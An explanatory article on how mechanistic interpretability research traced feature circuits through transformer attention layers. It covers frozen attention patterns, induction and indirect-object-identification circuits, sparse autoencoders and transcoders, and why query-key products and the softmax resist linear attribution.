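# How feature-level circuit analysis handled attention layers before attribution graphs froze attention patterns

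## What attention layers compute and what a feature circuit is

Feature-level circuit analysis is a method for explaining why a language model produces a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a neural network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what the network computes. The method breaks the model's computation into features, which are directions in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning, such as "this is a Polish surname". A circuit is a set of features and their influences on one another, leading from the prompt to the predicted next word.

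Modern language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. By the middle of 2024 researchers had a workable way to trace feature circuits through MLP layers, but attention layers were harder. They move information between words, and they also determine, for each prompt, which words the information comes from. Determining this involves multiplying features together, and a graph in which features simply add to one another cannot represent a product. Researchers tried several ways around this in 2023 and 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a simple one, which was to record where the model attended on a prompt and treat that as given. The paper's "attribution graphs" made this the usual practice, though the idea dates from 2021.

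### Tokens, the residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. For the token at position $i$, one block of the model does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h} h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

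The sum runs over the attention heads $h$ of the block. After the last block, the model converts the stream at the final token into one logit per vocabulary entry. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Circuit analysis constantly uses this fact to split a layer's input into named contributions. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream before each layer uses it. Most circuit work folds the normalisation into the neighbouring weights or holds the scaling factor constant.

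An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Information moves between tokens only in the attention layers.

### One attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them make a query, a key and a value from the stream at each token:

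$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of tokens:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

In practice models also divide the score by a constant. The softmax then turns the scores for one query token into positive weights that sum to one, the attention pattern:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

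The sum covers only the token itself and earlier ones, since these models predict text from left to right. The tokens compete: a higher score for one lowers the weight of all the rest. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back into the stream with its fourth matrix:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which the paper calls the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from a token once it attends there.

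The split suggests a two-step analysis, which Elhage and colleagues introduced as a thought experiment called "freezing attention patterns". The first step is to run the model once, record every head's pattern, and run the model again with those patterns forced into place. Each $A_{ij}$ is then a constant, so each head's output is a linear function of its input. If the model has no MLP layers and layer normalisation is ignored, the logits are also a linear function of the tokens, and an analyst can calculate exactly how much each token contributed and by which route. The second step is to ask how the patterns came about.

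They carried out both steps on small attention-only models, and the second proved very important. An earlier head can influence a later one through its values, keys or queries. Influence through values fits the linear picture, because two successive moves of information amount to one longer move. Influence through keys or queries changes where the later head attends, and freezing the attention pattern hides this completely.

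### Induction

The best-known case of influence through keys is induction, the continuation of a sequence that has already occurred once: after A B … A, the model predicts B. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with this prompt:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The model should continue with "Sally". Two heads in different layers suffice.

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it. At "Sally" it attends to "Aunt" and writes into the stream at "Sally" the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
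2. An induction head, in a later layer, acts at the final "Aunt". Its query carries "the current token is Aunt", and the key at "Sally" carries "the preceding token was Aunt". The two match, the score is high, and the head attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models and none in one-layer models, as the account predicts. They also ran the two-layer model on a repeating sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. According to a later correction, a software bug had hidden some connections, and two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

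The weights of larger models are too tangled to read this way, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. This definition does not cover all copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of head that copies whole words rather than single tokens and handles tasks such as word-level translation. For the "Aunt Sally" example, the two-head version is enough to show the problem.

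### Indirect object identification

The second example comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

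To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sends to one destination with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The destination could be the logits, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. A route mattered if this replacement shrank the logit gap. They found 26 heads in seven classes, and five of those classes do the main computation. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and each head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

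| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 ("went") | S1 | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and 0.10 more weakly | S2 | S1 | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and 5.8, 5.9 more weakly | S2 | the token after S1 | the same signal by another route |
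| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final token ("to") | S2 | a change in the name movers' queries that steers them away from S1 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final token | "Mary" | a higher logit for the name it attends to |

Of the other ten heads, two push against the correct answer, and eight are backups that take over when the name movers are missing.

In IOI, the output of the induction heads unexpectedly points to the position of the first "John", whereas in "Aunt Sally" such a head copies the token it attends to. The S-inhibition heads pass on this position signal along with the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences. The position signal moved the logit gap by about 2.3 and the name signal by about 1.0.

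The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit gap when every other head was replaced by its average output. But a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the logit gaps of the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. Wang and colleagues also say they did not understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns, the role of the MLP layers, or exactly what the position signal consists of. IOI still became a standard test for new methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same model.

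### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

A list of heads shows the route information takes through the model, but only vaguely what that information is. The same head may also do unrelated things on other text. Individual neurons are no better as units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

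A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few feature directions $d_n$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_n f_n(x)\, d_n$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features are off at any one token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The average number of active features per token is the L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on the residual stream and tested them on IOI in another small model, Pythia-410M. Shifting the model's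 answer required editing fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard decomposition.

What the dictionary misses is the error term:

$$\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a small model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, which is not negligible.

SAEs describe activations at one place in the model, and an MLP layer between two such places is still a tangle of nonlinear neurons. A "Polish surname" feature might drive some later feature on one prompt and have no effect on it on the next. A transcoder gets around the layer by imitating it. It has the form of an SAE, but its training target is the layer's output, not its input:

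$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, so using transcoders instead of SAEs doesn't seem to make features much harder to interpret.

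### Nodes, edges and closed circuits

In a feature circuit, a node is usually one feature at one token position, so a "Sally" feature active on two tokens makes two nodes. Token embeddings, output logits and error terms are nodes too. With transcoders, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ at the same token is a product of two numbers,

$$f_s \,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that the source writes and $e_t$ is the row of the target's encoder that detects it. The first factor depends on the prompt and the second only on weights. If the source sits at an earlier token $j$ and its influence reaches token $i$ through an attention head, the edge follows a value path and gains two more ingredients:

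$$f_s \, A_{ij}\, (e_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s)$$

When the attention pattern is frozen, the edges into a feature, plus bias terms, add up exactly to its activation before the ReLU. Marks and colleagues, who use SAEs, define an edge differently, as an estimate of how much the model's output would change if one altered the source and let the change travel only through the target.

In the last formula, $A_{ij}$ is just a number with no edges leading into it, so a circuit with frozen patterns can't explain why a head attended where it did. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the circuit contains an edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the logit for "Sally", but it omits the previous-token head's contribution, which acts through a key. On IOI, it omits the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries. "Mary" still reaches the output through the name movers, but nothing in the circuit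 accounts for the choice of "Mary" over "John".

A closed circuit traces every cause of the result, including where the heads attended, to earlier features or to the input. The term is used here for convenience and is not established. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) breaks the induction case into two questions: how the model came to carry "Sally" over to the second "Aunt", and how information about "Aunt" reached the first "Sally". Closing the circuit would require answering both. The second answer involves another head, whose attention pattern also needs explaining, and in IOI the chain is longer.

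Error terms also leave gaps. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, divide a circuit's starting points into "interpretable" ones, which are token and position embeddings, and "uninterpretable" ones, which are SAE errors. A circuit that depends on SAE errors is not fully explained, however well it handles attention.

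## Why query-key scores do not reduce to a linear graph of features

An attention score is the product of two sums, one over the features at the query token and one over the features at the key token. Multiplying the sums out gives an exact list of feature pairs, each with a definite contribution. The list can be enormous, but its length only adds computing time. The main obstacle is that a linear graph needs a separate contribution from each feature, and a factor in a product has no contribution of its own. The softmax is a further obstacle, since the attention one token receives depends on the scores of all the others.

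### Multiplying out the score

Suppose an SAE splits the residual stream at the query token $i$ into its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ (the active features plus the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$) and the error term $\varepsilon_i$, and does the same at the key token $j$. Substituting both into $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ gives

$$\begin{aligned} s_{ij} ={}& \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, w_{mn} \\ &+ \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, b_{\text{dec}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n + b_{\text{dec}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, b_{\text{dec}} \\ &+ \varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + \hat{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j \end{aligned}$$

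where $w_{mn} = d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n$ is the pair weight. The first line holds the feature pairs, the second the terms that involve the dictionary's bias, and the third everything the dictionary missed. The pair weight depends on the head and the dictionary, never on the prompt, and it can absorb the constant by which models divide the score. Order matters: "Aunt" in the query with "previous token was Aunt" in the key is a different pair from the reverse, and usually has a different weight.

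Papers differ in which of the three lines they keep. Ge and colleagues write the score as the double sum alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies features through the model's weights, keeps the bias terms but leaves out the error terms. Kamath and colleagues keep all three lines, so their terms add up to the model's actual score. The errors matter because they compound. If the reconstruction on each side were the true vector scaled to 90%, the feature and bias terms would account for only 81% of the score.

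GPT-2 and some other models also add their own bias vectors, $b_Q$ and $b_K$, to every query and key, which produces more terms of the same kind. A query feature multiplied by $b_K$ adds the same amount to the score of every key token, so the softmax cancels it. But a key feature multiplied by $b_Q$ makes the head favour certain tokens whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets in this way, mainly because of a bias. Such terms involve only one feature, so a linear graph could represent them.

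Position is more awkward. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, where a dictionary can treat them like anything else. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance $\tau = i - j$, and so does the pair weight:

$$w_{mn}(\tau) = d_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{\tau} W_K\, d_n$$

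The rotation $R_\tau$ acts on many two-dimensional planes at different speeds. Within one plane, a feature pair's contribution to the score varies with distance $\tau$ as $\cos(\theta\tau + \phi)$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0$, a pair that contributes 1 at distance zero contributes 0.88 at distance one, 0.07 at distance three and −0.99 at distance six. The same two features can therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another.

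Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this in a small four-layer model. They split the weight matrices, rather than the activations, into simple pieces that each read one direction in the residual stream. The attention score is still a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. One query piece in the second layer is active on almost every token. With a key piece that is also nearly always active, it interacts most strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones, which produces much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads. With a key piece for punctuation, newlines and words like "and", the same query piece interacts most strongly at longer distances.

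Biases and rotations together also create a term, $b_Q^{\top} R_\tau\, b_K$, that depends on distance but not on any feature. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) still keeps a single fixed query-key matrix per head by shifting each token's vector to absorb the biases and transforming it to absorb the rotation. This requires query and key matrices that are full rank and numerically well behaved, a condition that held in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The method makes the matrix much easier to analyse, but it moves the dependence on distance into the vectors, so a feature has a different effective direction at each position.

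Layer normalisation is the last complication in the algebra, because it divides each token's residual stream by a scale that depends on everything in that stream. If the scales at the query and key tokens are held at the values recorded on a prompt, the expansion is still exact, with every term divided by their product. Terms with the dictionary's bias on the key side then vary slightly from token to token, so they no longer cancel perfectly. But the scales also depend on the features. If removing the "Aunt" feature shrinks the scale at the query token by 10%, every remaining query-side contribution grows by about 11%.

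Without a prompt there is no recorded scale to use, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* normalises each feature direction separately, which is an approximation. To check it, the paper compares the resulting ranking of features with the ranking from no normalisation, over 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 across layers for queries, and from 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. This suggests that the approximation has little effect on which features rank highest, but it doesn't test the sizes of the contributions against what the model computes on real text.

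### Why a single feature has no share of its own

Take the final "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt as the query token and "Sally" as the key token, and suppose two features are active at each, with the activations in brackets. (The numbers are invented, and biases and errors are zero.)

| | "previous token was Aunt" (3) | "is a name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | weight 1, contributes 6 | weight 0 |
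| "name expected" (1) | weight 0 | weight 0.5, contributes 1 |

The score is 7. If the key token is fixed, the score is a linear function of the query features, rising by 3 per unit of "Aunt" and 1 per unit of "name expected". If the query token is fixed, the score is linear in the key features, rising by 2 per unit of "previous token was Aunt" and 0.5 per unit of "is a name".

The 3 depends on the prompt, because it is the activation of a feature at another token. If the earlier text had been "Uncle Sally", the 3 would have been a zero, and the "Aunt" feature would have added nothing to the score, however active it was. By contrast, a transcoder edge between features at the same token multiplies the source feature's activation by the same number on every prompt.

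Bushnaq and colleagues found a case of this dependence in their model. One query piece is strongly active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". Yet removing it usually matters only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is", because the key-side pieces it matches respond to those words. After "he" or "she", the query piece is just as active but generally has no match.

One way to measure each feature's contribution is to remove it and see how much the score falls. Removing either "Aunt" or "previous token was Aunt" lowers the score by 6, and removing either "name expected" or "is a name" lowers it by 1. These four effects sum to 14, twice the actual score, because each pair of features is counted once for each member. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score, a common shortcut, gives the same numbers.

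In any graph where influences on the score add, removing two features lowers the score by the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Here, removing "Aunt" lowers the score by 6, removing "previous token was Aunt" lowers it by 6, and removing both also lowers it by 6. No additive graph can reproduce this, whatever its edge weights, even if each feature's own influence is nonlinear.

One can of course adopt a rule that makes the shares add up to 7. The trouble is that there are several:

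| Rule | "Aunt" | "name expected" | "previous token was Aunt" | "is a name" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each feature alone | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Treat the key as constant | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Treat the query as constant | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Split each pair equally | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 7 |

Nothing in the model's computation favours one of the last three rows over the others. An equal split seems fair, and one established method, AttnLRP, uses it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half the credit. AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a model's output score backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs.

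Equal splitting is harder to justify with three factors, because the credit each one gets depends on how the multiplication is grouped, even though the result is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, equal splitting at each step gives the factors 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one factor to zero reduces the result by the full 24. Attention also has three factors, because the score multiplies a query by a key and the resulting weight then multiplies a value.

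An older solution gives the query and key no credit at all. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that multiplying inputs by gradients generally gives shares that don't add up across an attention head. In the simplest case, the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the scores and the vectors that the head moves. Since the head computes the scores from those same vectors, there is little reason to expect the discrepancy to vanish. The problem is worse in layer normalisation, where scaling up the input hardly changes the output, so the shares sum to almost nothing. The paper's remedy was to treat the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, which makes the shares add up but gives the query token no credit through the head. This method froze attention three years before attribution graphs did, and it outperformed existing methods on most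 of the text, image and molecule tasks in the paper.

You et al. compared this constant-weight rule with AttnLRP on sentiment classification in BERT, an older language model. The constant-weight rule more closely matched the effect of removing each input word. Most of its advantage came from the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's way of splitting products could do better in the early ones. AttnLRP has also done better on other benchmarks. A more complete account of attention therefore isn't automatically more accurate, at least when the task is to divide credit among input words. These experiments provide little evidence about tasks like induction, where the choice of token is most of what needs explaining.

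### From scores to attention

Everything so far concerns the score, but the head moves information according to the attention pattern. Suppose "Sally" has a single rival, "Bob", a name that doesn't follow "Aunt". Bob's "is a name" feature is also at 2, which gives him a score of 1 through "name expected". "Sally" then receives

$$A = \frac{e^7}{e^7 + e^1} = 0.9975$$

of the attention. Without the "Aunt" feature the scores are 1 and 1, and her share falls to 0.5.

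A linear estimate of this drop is far too small. The gradient of the softmax with respect to Sally's score is $A(1 - A)$, or about 0.0025, so a fall of 6 in the score would reduce attention by about 0.015, to 0.983, if the softmax were linear. The true drop is more than thirty times as large. At 0.9975 the softmax is saturated, so its curve is almost flat, and the gradient there does not reflect how steep the curve becomes at lower scores.

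This is a practical problem for attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that if only one key changes, the softmax is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of that key's score. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, they found that attribution patching had ranked many important queries and keys low. Many of these could change an attention weight substantially, which is consistent with saturation being the cause. Their fix recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model.

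The curve is also flat at the bottom. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. The weight on "Bob" is 0.0025, so its score would have to rise by about 6 for it to receive much attention. Three features that each raised the score by 2 would look useless individually, but together they would bring "Bob" level with "Sally".

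Competition between tokens causes a different kind of error. The feature "name expected" contributes 1 to the score for "Sally". Removing it lowers that score to 6, but it also lowers the score for "Bob" to 0, so the gap is still 6 and the attention to "Sally" is still 0.9975. Removing "is a name" at "Sally" also lowers the score for "Sally" by 1, but it leaves the score for "Bob" unchanged, so the attention to "Sally" falls to 0.9933. The two features look equally important in the score for "Sally", but only the second affects the attention pattern. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* treats queries and keys separately for a related reason. Each query has a fixed total of attention to distribute, and the keys compete for it.

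The attention a token receives also depends on how many other tokens compete for it. With 400 tokens like "Bob" instead of one, "Sally" would receive about half the attention, even though its score and every pair behind that score would be unchanged, so a list of the pairs at "Sally" can't explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. It provides the pairs at every token, including those that lower a score, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the inhibitory pairs that matter.

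Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, accounts for the competition between tokens when it looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. It removes signals, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight itself falls below a threshold. Its predecessor used a linear stand-in for attention, which brought spurious components into the circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 edges with the predecessor to 215 with ACC++. But ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the softmax.

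Much of the variation in scores also has practically no effect on the attention pattern. If one token scores 7 and two others score −10 and −20, both of the others receive practically no attention, so explaining the 10-point difference between them does not help explain the pattern. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 post by Wynroe and Sharkey, calls this "attention-irrelevant variance" and argues that it makes queries and keys poor targets for an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary trained to reconstruct them accurately would use up features on differences that the softmax erases.

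Conversely, some attention is not caused by any feature. With every feature removed, "Sally" and "Bob" would both score 0, and each would still receive half the attention. Features can explain why attention rose from 0.5 to 0.9975, but the first 0.5 comes from there being only two tokens. You et al. identify this default attention as a source of error for LRP, which divides it among the inputs as if they had produced it.

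### The number of pairs

Ge and colleagues use dictionaries of 24,576 features each. With one dictionary on the query side and one on the key side, pairing every query feature with every key feature gives about 604 million weights for one head, and about 87 billion for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. But they use a separate dictionary for each earlier module that writes into the residual stream, so a head in the last layer has 23 dictionaries on each side. That makes 529 pairs of dictionaries, each with about 604 million weights.

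An analyst doesn't need to store all 604 million weights for a head in GPT-2 Small. The head's query and key matrices contain fewer than 100,000 numbers, and together with the dictionary they determine every weight, so any weight can be calculated when it is needed. Most features are also off at any given token. With 50 active on each side, a pair of tokens involves 2,500 feature pairs. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of tokens, which gives about 13 million terms per head, or 1.8 billion for the whole model. This is a lot to calculate and far too much to read, but most of the terms are presumably tiny, and an analyst will normally want to explain only a few attention scores.

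It is harder to tell which pairs matter across prompts. Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons why sorting the table by weight doesn't work well. First, the weight doesn't include how strongly the features fire, so a pair with a large weight may contribute little in practice. Second, some pairs never occur together in real text, or never in the right order. Such a pair can have a large weight because the weight never harms the model's performance.

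Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask to delete pairs that weren't needed to reproduce the attention pattern. Their smaller dictionaries, with 2,400 features on each side, gave about 69 million entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and the mask removed more than 99.9% of them while leaving the patterns largely intact. Most of the deleted entries belonged to features that never fired, but among features that did fire, the mask still removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. So the relevant pairs may be few enough to manage, though finding them took a training run that started from the full table.

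### Using pairs as nodes

Since pairs of features contribute to the score, each pair could be a node in the graph. In the example, one node would pair "Aunt" with "previous token was Aunt" and contribute 6, and another would pair "name expected" with "is a name" and contribute 1. The score would be the sum of these contributions, with no double counting and no arbitrary rule for dividing credit.

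This even gets partway through the softmax. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights is exactly the difference between the two scores:

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

So feature pairs can fully explain why the head attended more to "Sally" than to "Bob". The log ratio of the two attention weights is 6, and all of it comes from the "Aunt" pair, since the name pair adds 1 to both tokens' scores and cancels. The attention weight of 0.9975 can't be divided among the pairs in the same way, because it depends on every token in the row through a sum of exponentials.

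The graph as a whole is still not linear, because a pair node's value is the product of its two parents. The multiplication now happens one step earlier. Attribution graphs measure influence between distant nodes by multiplying the edge weights along each path and adding the results. Tracing the 6 back through both parents this way assigns the full 6 to each, so the total is 12 again.

Expanding each pair into pairs of earlier features can avoid this, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Suppose "Aunt" gets 1.5 of its activation from one earlier feature and 0.5 from another, and "previous token was Aunt" gets 2 and 1 from two others. The single pair that contributes 6 to the score becomes four pairs that contribute 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With ten sources for each feature, it would become a hundred pairs.

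The products in the expansion soon involve more than two features. The feature "previous token was Aunt" comes from the previous-token head, which had its own query and key, so explaining that head's attention as well brings more features into each product. Even without the softmax, a head's output is a product of a query, a key and a value, all of which come from the residual stream. Two layers of such heads can therefore produce products of nine features, and twelve layers, as in GPT-2 Small, can produce products of more than half a million features.

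Researchers who use feature pairs keep them outside the linear graph. Ge and colleagues first hold attention fixed and trace the output back through value paths and transcoders. They then pick out the attention scores that seem important, expand those into feature pairs, and trace the features in the leading pairs back through the linear graph. They may repeat this several times when one head's attention depends on another's. Apart from dictionary errors, each linear trace is exact for the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The analyst chooses which scores to expand and how many pairs to follow.

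## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, 2023 to 2024

By late 2023, Bricken et al. had trained an SAE on the neurons of an MLP layer, and Cunningham and colleagues had trained SAEs on the residual stream. Neither approach isolates what an attention layer contributes, because MLP neurons come after attention has moved the information, and a feature in the residual stream may come from any earlier layer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers instead. They posted results for a small two-layer model in January 2024, extended the work to GPT-2 Small in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, and released the full paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, in June.

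### Training on the joined head outputs

Kissane and colleagues train SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, taken before each head's output matrix acts on them. For head $h$ at token $i$, this output is a weighted average of value vectors, $z_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)}$. In GPT-2 Small, concatenating the 64-dimensional outputs of a layer's twelve heads gives a 768-dimensional vector $z_i$, and one SAE per layer reconstructs this vector.

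Kissane et al. trained their SAEs on the concatenated head outputs, before the output matrices. They expected to find the same features as SAEs trained after the output matrices, because those matrices apply a linear map. Before this map, each feature direction consists of twelve slices, one per head. Afterward, all the heads write into the same space, so a feature's direction no longer directly shows which head it came from. Using one SAE for the whole layer, instead of one per head, also allows for features that several heads produce together.

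### Attributing features to heads and tokens

The slices provide a simple measure of how much each head has to do with a feature. If $d_n^{(h)}$ is the slice of feature $n$'s decoder direction that belongs to head $h$, the head's share is

$$r_{n,h} = \frac{\|d_n^{(h)}\|}{\sum_{h'} \|d_n^{(h')}\|}$$

If a feature's slice has length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and zero for the rest, the two heads have shares of 0.57 and 0.43. These shares depend only on the SAE's weights, so an analyst can sort all the features in a layer by head without running the model. But they are only a proxy for what the heads contribute on actual text.

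To find the contributions on a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, which relies on the encoder. A feature's activation before the ReLU is a dot product with $z_i$, so it splits exactly into one term for each head and source token:

$$f_n^{\text{pre}}(z_i) = \sum_h e_n^{(h)} \cdot z_i^{(h)} + b_n = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)} \left( e_n^{(h)} \cdot v_j^{(h)} \right) + b_n$$

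Here $e_n^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s slice of the encoder row and $b_n$ collects the biases. Summing the terms over source tokens $j$ gives the attribution by head, and summing them over heads gives the attribution by source token.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature meaning "Sally comes next" is active at the final "Aunt" of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. One head gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.9, and the dot product of the encoder slice with the value vector at "Sally" is 10, so this term contributes 9. A second head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.5 and has a dot product of 2, so it contributes 1. If all other terms are zero, the first head accounts for 90% of the activation, and all of the activation comes from the token "Sally".

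The split by token treats the attention weights as constants, as Elhage and colleagues did in their 2021 thought experiment. Kissane and colleagues also built a recursive version, which repeats the attribution through earlier attention layers.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

To measure how well an SAE preserves what the model needs, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activation with its reconstruction and recorded the model's prediction loss. They expressed the result on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the original loss:

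$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

To assess interpretability, two of the paper's authors inspected 30 random features from each SAE, excluding "dead" features, which almost never activate. For each feature, they looked for a clear pattern in the 20 examples that activated it most strongly and in a random selection of weaker ones.

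Ge and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers, after the output matrices, and scored them on a similar loss measure. The table compares the two sets of SAEs.

| Layer | L0, Kissane | Loss recovered, Kissane | Interpretable, Kissane | L0, Ge | Loss recovered, Ge | Variance explained, Ge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 30 | 99% | 92% |
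| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 66 | 97% | 82% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 70 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 54 | 87% | 69% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 87 | 90% | 75% |
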